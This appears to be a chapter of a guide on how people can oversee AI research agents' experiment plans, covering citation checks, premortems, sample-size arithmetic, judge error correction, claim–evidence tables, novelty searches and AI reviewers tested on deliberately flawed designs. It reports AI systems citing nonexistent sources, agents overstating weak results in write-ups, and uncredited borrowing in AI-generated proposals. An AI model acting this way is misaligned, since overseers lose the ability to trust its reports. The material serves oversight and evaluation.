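Checking a few references is not enough, because most affected papers contain a few false references among many real ones. If one of 30 references is false, a random check of five will find it one time in six. Software can check them all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited and found that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for agents that search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. When three models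 were given a tool for checking links, their share of dead links fell below 1%. The systems date from 2025, so current rates may differ.

A reference can be wrong even if its link works or its title is real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a computing education reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors. The check should therefore also cover authors and year.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. In their survey, Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only about half the sentences. Newer systems may do better, but Ding and colleagues also report that specially trained checkers reached only about 80% on a standard accuracy score. They warn that summaries can combine several papers into a claim found in none of them. The agent should quote the exact passage behind each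 important claim, and the overseer should open the source and read the text around that passage.

A citation may be genuine and accurate but concern a situation different from the team's. Suppose the agent cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that large models did better on unfiltered text, as a reason to keep all the dialogues. That experiment concerned web text for a model's initial training, but the chatbot team is choosing dialogues for later training. Before relying on the result, the overseer should compare the paper's data, kind of training, model size and outcome measure with the team's. This takes time, so it makes sense to do it only for citations that support an entry in the register.

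### Imagining that the study has failed

These checks cover only assumptions that somebody has noticed. A premortem can uncover others. *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), by the psychologist Gary Klein, describes the usual procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes independently writing down possible reasons.

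The evidence for premortems is modest. A 1989 experiment found that people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Klein later described this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but *The premortem* points out that the experiment did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

In a later study, *Premortem light*, teams used a short premortem for half of a set of challenges and their usual method of evaluating plans for the other half. They made better plans and fewer errors with the premortem, and the course took no longer overall. However, *Problems with Premortems* (2021) found that the exercise reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame failure on causes outside their control, such as bad luck. A premortem seems worth trying on an experiment plan because it takes only minutes, though success in team challenges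 doesn't establish that it improves research designs.

For the filtering plan, the overseer might imagine that the team has spent the money and still can't decide whether to use the filter. The overseer should write down possible reasons for this before asking the agent for its own, so that the agent's list doesn't limit which reasons they consider. Reasons that concern the design are more useful than ones such as a server failure. For example, the chatbot may have rarely made false statements on the chosen questions, or the filter may have removed rude dialogues and left inaccurate ones. Each plausible reason goes in the register.

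### Pilots that can stop the project early

A pilot is a small trial that tests whether the main experiment can work. For the filtering plan, the pilot that takes the least work requires no model training. A person reads 100 removed and 100 kept dialogues, in random order, and marks those with false statements. If 30% of all removed dialogues and 10% of all kept ones contained false statements, the team would detect a difference about 95% of the time. If the two shares look similar in the sample, the team should reconsider the filter before running anything else.

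The team can also ask the existing chatbot 200 questions. If the true rate is 20%, the estimate will usually fall between about 14% and 26%. If the rate turns out to be 4%, lowering it by a quarter would change it by only one percentage point, and detecting that change would take about 5,300 questions per model. The team could then choose harder questions or decide that the problem is too small to pursue.

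A pilot is much less useful for estimating the effect itself. With 50 questions per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 15 points either way, so a useful filter could easily appear harmful. Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned reasonable ideas after small tests like this. The stopping rule should depend on something the pilot can measure well, such as the current error rate or the cost of training, and the overseer should set it before seeing the results.

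### How many questions the comparison needs

Ding and colleagues list power analysis among the steps that research agents most often omit. The calculation starts with the rates the team expects. For two models with false-answer rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of questions per model is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual answers vary. For a fall from 20% to 15%, the formula gives about 903 questions, and a slightly more exact version gives 906. The agent's original 200 questions would give about a 26% chance of detecting that fall.

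These figures treat all answers as independent and assume a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. When 20% of answers are false, it flags

0.80 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 24%.

When 15% are false, it flags 20.5%. The true difference of 5 points therefore appears as 3.5 points, and detecting it takes about 2,216 questions per model. With 200 per model, power would fall to about 13%.

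| True rates of false answers | Judge | Visible difference | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 15% | Perfect | 5 points | 906 |
| 20% and 15% | Imperfect | 3.5 points | 2,216 |
| 20% and 17% | Perfect | 3 points | about 2,630 |
| 20% and 17% | Imperfect | 2.1 points | about 6,300 |
| 16% and 15% | Perfect | 1 point | about 20,600 |
| 16% and 15% | Imperfect | 0.7 points | about 53,000 |

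The required sample grows quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a one-point fall, the size that remained after the comparison with a random subset, takes more than twenty times as many questions as detecting a five-point fall.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can recover the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that, for this judge, becomes

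true rate = (flagged rate − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10).

A flagged rate of 24% corrects to the true rate of 20%. The correction restores the size of the difference but not the lost power, because dividing by 0.70 enlarges the random error by the same proportion as the difference.

Estimating the judge's error rates requires answers that a person has also marked. Under the brief, the agent had to stop if the judge disagreed with a person on more than five of 50 trial answers. This judge would disagree on six of 50 on average, so it would fail the check only slightly more than half the time. Only about ten of the 50 answers would be false, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 80% of false answers from one that catches 95%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten true and ten false answers, then marking more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In one of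 their examples, it takes about 200 marked answers to narrow the 95% confidence interval for a single model's rate to less than 10 percentage points.

More seriously, the judge may make different mistakes on the two models. Suppose both models give false answers 20% of the time and the judge catches 80% of those, but it wrongly flags 10% of the unfiltered model's true answers and only 6% of the filtered model's, perhaps because of their style. The flagged rates would then be 24% and 20.8%, so the filter would appear to lower the rate by 3.2 points even though it prevented no false answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this difference in the judge's errors as the main risk of applying one correction to both models.

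A person should therefore mark answers from both models. Reliably detecting the difference between 10% and 6% would take about 700 true answers from each, which is almost as much work as marking the whole 906-question test by hand. For important decisions, it may be simpler to have people mark the main test and use the judge only for exploratory results.

### Using the same questions and repeating the training

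The calculation so far would suit two models that answered different questions. If both answer the same ones, the team can compare them question by question, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of such a paired difference as

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the requirement for a five-point fall drops from 906 questions to about 450. That is a realistic saving, since Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many tests and model pairs that pairing typically halves the variance. The team can use *evalci* (2026), a software library, to calculate power with an allowance for such correlation.

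Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers may vary. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when their scores were treated as separate samples. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. The analysis must average the answers to each question first, because counting ten answers to one question as ten independent observations would make the result look far too precise. Related questions cause the same problem. Miller found that allowing for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

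None of this accounts for differences between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points between seeds when training a 35-billion-parameter model, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that it tested. If the chatbot varied that much, detecting a five-point difference would take

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.4² / 5² ≈ 12.2,

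or at least 13 training runs per condition, even with unlimited questions. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same formula gives less than one run, though the team would need several to find out that the variation was so small.

Variation between runs depends heavily on what researchers measure. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculates that comparisons of speech models would need from one to 94 runs per condition, depending on the measure and the size of the difference. These figures are rough because they come from only six runs. An agent should therefore estimate the variation for its own experiment instead of using a number from another study.

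The number of runs the team needs also depends on what it is deciding. Comparing the two models it has already trained is enough if the team will release one of them, but it needs repeated runs if it will train a new model with the filter.

### Null results and the smallest effect worth detecting

If the team runs the 200-question experiment and finds no significant difference, the filter could still be more effective than the agent predicted. Even if both models gave false answers exactly 20% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of 7.8 percentage points to a rise of 7.8.

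Bayes' rule shows how little such a result should change the team's mind. Suppose the team initially thinks it equally likely that the filter does nothing and that it lowers the rate by five points. A null result occurs 95% of the time in the first case and 74% of the time in the second. After seeing one, the probability that the filter works should fall from 50% to

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.95) ≈ 44%.

With 906 questions, it would fall to about 17%.

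People often treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect, so an overseer can't assume that an agent trained on their writing will avoid this mistake. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant result. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles make the mistake. None of the 599 stated the smallest effect of interest.

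That smallest effect makes a null result informative. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that any effect is too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and, before comparing two results, sets the limits within which they count as equivalent. Similarly, under the filtering brief, the team should drop the filter only if the whole interval lies below a 3-point fall. If the filter has no effect, an 80% chance of meeting this condition requires about 2,800 questions per model with separate samples, or about 1,400 with paired questions and a correlation of 0.5. Pairing therefore brings the experiment within the brief's limit of 2,000, provided the judge is accurate.

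The team should choose the smallest effect worth detecting by weighing the filter's cost against the false answers it would prevent. If the chatbot answers 10,000 factual questions a week, each one-point fall in the rate of false answers prevents about 100 of them a week. The team might decide that the filter is worth maintaining only if it prevents at least 300 a week, which gives a threshold of 3 points. The agent's predicted effect is a poor threshold because a smaller effect may still be worthwhile. The smallest effect the budget can detect is also a poor threshold because it depends on the team's money, not on the filter's value.

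The brief also requires an observed fall of at least 3 points before the team adopts the filter. A filter that lowers the rate by exactly 3 points would meet that condition only about half the time, however many questions the team asked. To adopt such a filter reliably, the team would have to set the threshold below 3 points and accept a greater risk of adopting a slightly less effective one.

When the budget can't cover the necessary sample, the agent may propose a smaller version of the experiment anyway. The overseer can ask for a more accurate judge or more repeated answers, or choose a question with a larger expected effect. If none of these brings the experiment within budget, the money is better spent on another study.

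## Checking the strength and novelty of the claims

The filtering plan's intended claim is still "filtering makes language models more truthful", although the team has since added a random subset, fixed the length of the answers and settled on about 1,500 questions that people will mark. An overseer can judge before the run whether this design could support the claim.

The experiment can provide evidence about what the filter does, but whether the idea is new depends on what other people have already done.

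### Writing the conclusions before the results

The overseer asks the agent to write the conclusion it would draw from each possible outcome. Otherwise, the agent will probably prepare only for the result it expects. Such expectations are unreliable, as AI ideas' scores fell after researchers carried them out. In the filtering plan, the main comparison is now between a model trained on the 60,000 dialogues the filter selects and one trained on a random 60,000. The decision rule in the brief defines the possible outcomes.

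| Fall in the rate of false answers | Agent's draft conclusion | Conclusion the design supports |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero | Filtering makes language models more truthful | On these questions, this chatbot gave fewer false answers with the filter's selection than with a random one |
| Interval entirely below 3 points, but not entirely below zero | Filtering has no effect on truthfulness | Any benefit on these questions is too small to justify the filter |
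| Interval entirely below zero (a rise) | The filter needs tuning before its benefits appear | This chatbot gave more false answers with the filter's selection |
| Anything else | Filtering shows a promising trend | The experiment did not settle whether the filter is worth using |

The overseer can also use the drafts to check whether the experiment can test the hypothesis. Here the agent would count only one of the four outcomes against filtering, and would treat even a rise in false answers as a reason to keep going. If an agent can't name any result that would change its conclusion, the overseer should send the plan back.

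The overseer then checks whether each conclusion claims too much about population, setting, cause, size or certainty. The agent's first conclusion is about all language models, but the team is training one chatbot. It is also about truthfulness in general, but the test covers only one set of questions with answers of similar length. The cause is uncertain too, because the filter may still have changed the mix of topics as well as the quality of the dialogues.

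Checking the size takes a short calculation. Suppose the random-subset model gives false answers to 20% of the 1,500 questions and the filtered model to 16%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. The standard error of the difference is

√[(0.160 + 0.134 − 0.147) / 1,500] ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 6 points. This result meets the brief's condition for adopting the filter. But the agent can't conclude that the filter lowers the rate by at least 3 points, because a true fall of 2 points is also compatible with the data. The agent could also describe the same result as "a fifth fewer false answers", which sounds larger, so the draft conclusion should specify percentage points.

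If the team trains each model only once, it should draw conclusions only about these two models, not about future training runs.

### Matching each claim to a measurement

A plan usually makes claims beyond the one under "intended claim". These appear in the title, the motivation and the list of expected benefits, where they are easy to overlook. The agent lists each claim in its own row of a claim–evidence table, with the measurement that would support it.

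| Claim in the filtering plan | Measurement that would support it | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The filtered model gives fewer false answers | People's marks on the main test | Keep |
| The filter removes inaccurate dialogues | A person's reading of 200 dialogues in the pilot | Keep if the pilot confirms it |
| The chatbot remains as informative | None | Count correct statements as well |
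| Filtering saves money | Training costs only | Add the cost of running the filter |
| The method works for other chatbots | None | Delete |
| Nobody has tested this before | None in the experiment | Search the literature |

When a plan makes a claim that no measurement tests, the overseer can add a measurement or delete the claim. For example, if people are already marking a chatbot's answers, counting the correct statements takes little extra work, so the overseer can add that count. The overseer can delete a claim about other chatbots, because testing them would require a much larger experiment than the team needs for its decision.

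For each row, the overseer should ask what the measurement would show if the claim were false, because a measurement that would give the same result either way does not test the claim.

### The A-Lab materials

The strength and novelty of claims were at the centre of a dispute about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described how the lab's robots made inorganic powders from computer-predicted recipes. Software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. The paper reported that the lab made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

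Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the products and concluded that none of them was new. The predicted crystals had each element in its own positions, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this disorder. If two elements scatter X-rays similarly, the ordered and disordered versions can produce almost the same pattern, so a good match with the predicted pattern is weak evidence that the predicted material formed. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers must also test whether any known material that could realistically form would explain the pattern.

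They also criticise how the A-Lab team defined "new". The team chose targets labelled as theoretical in the Materials Project, a database of computed materials. Compounds got this label because they were absent from a large database of known crystals. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and many known compounds are missing from the crystal database.

The A-Lab team has since corrected its article. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They stand by 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the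 accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The correction does more to settle whether the materials were new than whether they were correctly identified, since Leeman and colleagues consider most of the products misidentified. According to Chemistry World, one of the A-Lab researchers acknowledged that people would have characterised the products better and stressed that the laboratory still needs a human in the loop.

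A plan review could have raised two of these problems before the first synthesis. A claim–evidence table with a row for "new material" would have required a definition of "new" and a measurement that could rule out known alternatives. The review could not have shown that particular patterns fitted poorly, because the patterns did not exist yet. It also could not have found three compounds that other researchers reported after the prediction team took its copy of the crystal database. The overseer therefore needs to repeat the novelty check before publication.

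### Finding earlier work under another name

The known materials were hard to find partly because the databases described them differently or left them out. Research ideas can be similarly hard to find because an agent may describe an existing method in unfamiliar terms.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, all proposals, by running the agent from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's 2024 study with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The others were four example proposals from that study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

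The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check. Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents, including seven with a score of 5. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors in six more cases. Including these would bring the total to 36%.

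One of the confirmed cases was an example proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Every part of it corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper. Its "resonance graph", for example, matched the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly the items in a network are connected. The expert reviewers in the 2024 study, who were scoring novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source, had not noticed the match.

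Experts told to look for plagiarism may also see too much of it. The source authors appear to have assessed 18 accusations and lowered six below a score of 4. If they had lowered the same share of the six unconfirmed accusations, the total would be about 32%. A score of 4 is also open to dispute, because much legitimate research combines earlier methods, though it should credit them. Gupta and Pruthi recruited experts through their own professional networks and let most of them choose three of five proposals to examine. However, the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

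A more important limitation is that the experts examined no human-written proposals. The study therefore shows that uncredited borrowing was common in these documents, but not that AI systems borrow more than people do. All the new proposals also came from one old model. Gupta and Pruthi advise against dismissing AI-generated research wholesale.

Their test of automatic detection helps decide where an overseer should spend time. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o received a proposal together with its source, it recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source with an academic search engine, Claude caught 51.3% of the cases and GPT-4o 68.5%. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 they received. Finding the source was therefore harder than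 recognising the copying. Because every proposal was a copy, the test doesn't measure how often the tools would wrongly flag original work as copied.

A search by mechanism describes what a method takes in, what it does with that input and what it produces, without using the agent's name for the method. Suppose the agent calls its filtering method "dialogue refinement for truth alignment". A search for that phrase might find nothing, but a search for "train on the examples a model scores highest, then count factual errors" should lead to earlier work on data selection.

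The agent then lists the closest papers it has found and compares its method with each, part by part. The overseer opens the papers and checks whether the methods differ in more than vocabulary. If the only real difference is the dataset, the team can claim a new test of a known method, which may still be worth running.

The overseer asks a specialist which earlier paper the plan most resembles. This is better than asking how novel the plan seems, because the specialist has to name a paper that others can check. Asking for a part-by-part comparison also guards against accusations based only on a general resemblance.

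### The CRISPR-like enzyme finding

Even a good literature search can't find work that nobody has published. On September 23, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that agents running Claude had found an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes it as a "novel family" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that normally copy RNA into DNA. The gene for each enzyme is next to a series of repeated DNA units, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that researchers adapted for gene editing. About 950 agents worked for some 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says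 Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched his team's unpublished work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year, and that he was concerned Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models. According to the same article, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s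 ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The announcement made several claims that need different evidence. A literature search can support the claim that nobody had published the pattern, and Mestre's account doesn't contradict that claim. But a search can't show that nobody knew about the pattern. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew of these systems, so asking several specialists might have revealed the problem. Asking one may not be enough, since Feng Zhang, a CRISPR researcher who reviewed the preprint, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Specialists may also be unwilling to tell a possible competitor about unpublished work.

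A claim–evidence table would also have shown that nobody had measured what the system does. Anthropic said the function was unknown, and Yoon and colleagues write that they have not shown the enzyme is active. Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "discovery". *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), cited one biologist's view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that working out its function is the discovery.

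Supporting the claim that Claude needed little direction requires a record of what people contributed. Yoon and colleagues report that the search ran without human intervention, but that they directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic said its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. If the plan had included a row for autonomy, it could have required a log of human instructions for the search and the analysis, and a separate claim about each.

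A plan review could not have settled whether Mestre's conversations influenced the model. According to Yoon and colleagues, the session transcripts show that Claude noticed the repeats while examining the DNA directly. This is evidence of how the search proceeded, but it can't rule out every influence from training. Settling that would require examining the training data, which only Anthropic can permit.

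### Weak results in confident write-ups

Agents can also overstate results when nobody disputes the novelty of the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a training method as effective as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models in the main test had never seen the paper describing it. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results.

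A write-up can mislead without containing a false number. For example, if the human method raises a score from 40 to 60, an agent that achieves 15% of this gain reaches 43. "Our method improves on the baseline" would be true of both methods, so a reader would need the size of the improvement to tell them apart.

Writing the conclusions in advance could have helped here. The overseer could set the smallest gain that would count as a success, and the agent would have to write what it would conclude from a smaller one. In ordinary research, however, the overseer can't use the unseen human method as the standard, because nobody knows how well the best undiscovered method would perform. A carefully tuned baseline and a minimum useful gain are more practical standards.

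An agent can also write a different conclusion after the run from the one approved, so the overseer has to compare the final report with the plan. The test covers only one human method, and these two results can't establish how often agents exaggerate in general. Two newer models came closer to the human result without fully matching it, but they had already been exposed to the method.

### A claim the filtering experiment can support

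After these checks, the team could replace "filtering makes language models more truthful" with the following claim, leaving the numbers blank until the results arrive:

"On 1,500 factual questions, this chatbot gave false answers X percentage points less often (95% confidence interval Y to Z) after training on the 60,000 dialogues this filter selected than after training on 60,000 chosen at random. Its answers were of similar length in both cases."

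This wording is for a positive result, and the agent should keep the other draft conclusions beside it. A claim about filtering in general would require several filters as well as several models. The team doesn't need to claim novelty to decide about one release, because a filter can be worth using even if someone else tested it first. If the team later wants to publish the result, it should compare the method with the closest earlier work.

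Adding caveats to the original claim would not achieve the same thing. Suppose the team had kept the agent's first design, without the random subset. The agent could write that filtering "may" improve truthfulness "in some settings" and that future work should examine the effect of dataset size. These statements would be hard to dispute, but readers still could not tell whether the filter's choices had any effect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested responded to criticism by adding caveats like these.

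A caveat such as "on 1,500 factual questions" is useful because it limits the claim to what the experiment tested. If the caveat is that something else could explain the whole result, the experiment hasn't answered its question. The team can add the missing control before the run, but may not have the budget to add it afterwards.

Excessive caution can also mislead the team. In the calculation above, the fall was 4 points, with an interval from 2 to 6. If the agent reported only that the results were preliminary and no firm conclusion was possible, the team might release the random-subset model instead. If users asked 10,000 factual questions a week similar to those in the test, that model would give roughly 200 to 600 more false answers a week. Similarly, if the result is negative and the whole interval lies below a 3-point fall, an agent that reports only that "more research is needed"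 fails to tell the team that it can drop the filter.

Hedging every sentence equally makes it harder to see which conclusions are weak. The agent should say which claim each doubt applies to and why. "We trained each model only once, so the difference may change with retraining" is more useful than "these findings should be interpreted with caution", because the overseer can see which experiment would reduce the uncertainty.

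## What AI reviewers catch and miss

Checking a plan's comparisons, assumptions and claims by hand can take hours, so an overseer may want to give the work to an AI reviewer, a language model that criticises, scores or compares plans. The overseer can ask for a review in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Kind of review | What the overseer receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open criticism | A list of objections | Serious and trivial objections may appear side by side |
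| Score | A number or a verdict | It depends heavily on how the overseer words the request |
| Rubric | A mark for each requirement | It ignores anything the rubric leaves out |
| Comparison | A choice between two designs | It can depend on which design comes first |
| Proposer and critic | A plan that one model revises as another criticises it | It may end without the critic's approval |

Models can produce objections worth reading. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) rates criticisms of behavioural experiments on a scale where 2 means a valid point that a researcher might reasonably accept as a trade-off, and 3 means a fault that could seriously compromise the results. Two AI reviewers' criticisms averaged 2.31 and 2.44. But an overseer also needs to know which objections matter most, and the AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study included the main faults but didn't rank them.

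Ratings like these also don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. Researchers can measure this by planting faults in a plan and checking whether a reviewer notices them. Thorne, James and colleagues did this with six real British grant proposals in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026). Reviewing a proposal section by section caught more faults than reading it all at once. A panel of five AI personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, did no better than a single reading. All the systems largely missed flaws in clarity. The models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so larger ones may do better.

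### How Tampered ML plants its flaws

The most detailed evidence on flawed experiment designs comes from Tampered ML, which Ebadian and colleagues published in October 2026. They started with highly rated papers from three leading machine learning conferences. A language model extracted the details of one experiment from each paper, including its data, controls and metrics, and rewrote them as a proposal. A model then chose one flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The typical proposal was about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text.

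Automatic checks removed pairs in which the edit did not change the experiment, the flaw was impossible to spot without the original paper, or the wording gave away the altered version. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a panel of models solved easily. The remaining 1,858 pairs are therefore harder than a random set of flawed plans. They contain eight types of flaw, which might appear in the invented filtering plan as follows:

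| Type of flaw | Example in the filtering plan |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The filtered model also trains for fewer steps |
| Blocked mechanism | The questions are so easy that the unfiltered chatbot makes no errors |
| Measurement mismatch | The judge marks how confident an answer sounds |
| Unfair comparison | Only the filtered model gets carefully tuned settings |
| Degenerate comparison | The filter keeps every dialogue, so the two conditions are identical |
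| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The statistical test assumes independent answers, but many questions are near-copies |
| Circular evaluation | The model that selected the dialogues also marks the answers |
| Data leakage | Some test questions appear in the training dialogues |

Confounded comparisons account for 20.5% of the pairs and data leakage for 2.8%.

People with graduate-level training in machine learning then checked 210 pairs, one person per pair. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which one was altered. After seeing the intended flaw, they judged whether it was real and serious, and accepted 166 of the 210. The sample overrepresented difficult pairs, and after adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full collection is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). For most rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed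 but not that it had clearly become worse.

Before they learned the answer, the reviewers picked the original design in only 59% of pairs. This suggests that an overseer could easily miss such flaws too, though it doesn't measure how well people would do on the whole collection, because the sample was unusually hard and reviewers could answer "unclear". Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people accepted only 66% of the sampled pairs that three of the strongest models had all failed.

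### Comparing two plans and scoring one

Each model saw every pair twice, with the designs in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the original both times. Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

The order of the two designs made a large difference for some models. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in just one order, that order was often the one with the original design first. These correct answers were rarely lucky guesses, since Opus 4.6's explanation identified the planted flaw in 92% of such cases. In one pair, a model criticised a design for leaving failures out of a win rate, but with the order reversed, it argued that leaving them out solved the problem "perfectly". Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for the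 effect.

An overseer who asks an AI reviewer only once to compare two designs may receive a persuasive argument for the worse one. Asking again with the designs in reverse order takes little effort. If the answers disagree, the overseer should examine the disputed detail instead of choosing the more convincing explanation.

Usually, though, the overseer has only one plan to judge. For 1,000 of the pairs, Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design separately three times, from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average. Opus 5 was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it could see both designs, it chose correctly in roughly 86% to 88% of single presentations of a pair. Every model was less accurate when it scored designs separately, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

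Even 68.8% may overstate how useful the scores are for approving plans. Suppose a model gives the original design 82 and the flawed one 78. The pair counts as correct, but both scores fall in the range that the instructions define as "sound". An overseer who saw only the flawed plan would have no reason to reject it based on its score.

### Mistaking detail, disclosure and convention for rigour

Models that chose the flawed design had often noticed the problem but given it too little weight. One model recognised that image captions gave the method information it should not have had, but preferred that design because the plan disclosed this. Another favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice. Models also treated extra detail as evidence of care and repeated the flawed plan's own justification as if it were independent support.

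AI-drafted plans are likely to lead to this mistake because they tend to be detailed and fluent. For example, the filtering plan might include the sentence "Following standard practice, we train each model for exactly three passes through its data." This sounds careful, but the model with 60,000 dialogues would receive 40% less training than the one with 100,000. An overseer could remove the agent's justifications and phrases such as "standard practice" before sending the design to an AI reviewer, but nobody appears to have tested whether that helps.

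An AI reviewer may not score a plan higher for including a useful detail. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared proposals with and without a statement of which result would prove them wrong, and the AI judge did not systematically prefer the ones with it. The overseer therefore can't assume that a plan with a high score includes such a statement.

### Which instructions help

Ebadian and colleagues tried more specific instructions on 896 difficult pairs of designs. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose better when told that one design contained a flaw, and naming the type of flaw produced the largest further improvement. Giving them separate reviews of each design also helped, especially Opus 4.7, even without any hint that one design was altered.

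Some of the improvement over the ordinary instructions may be due to chance. At least one of three models, including these two, had failed each of the 896 pairs, and a model might solve some of them on a second attempt anyway. Chance would not explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than just mentioning a flaw.

An overseer can't use all of these methods directly, because some require information that the review is supposed to provide.

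| Method | What the overseer would need to know |
|---|---|
| Say that one design has a flaw | That a flaw exists |
| Name the type of flaw | Which type it is |
| Review each design separately | Nothing more |
| Reverse the order | Nothing more, but there must be two designs |

The overseer can say that a flaw may exist without claiming to know that it does. The overseer can ask about each of the eight types in turn, but every question adds another chance of a false alarm, as with repeated statistical tests. If each question had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the alarms were independent, a sound plan would have about a 34% chance of getting at least one.

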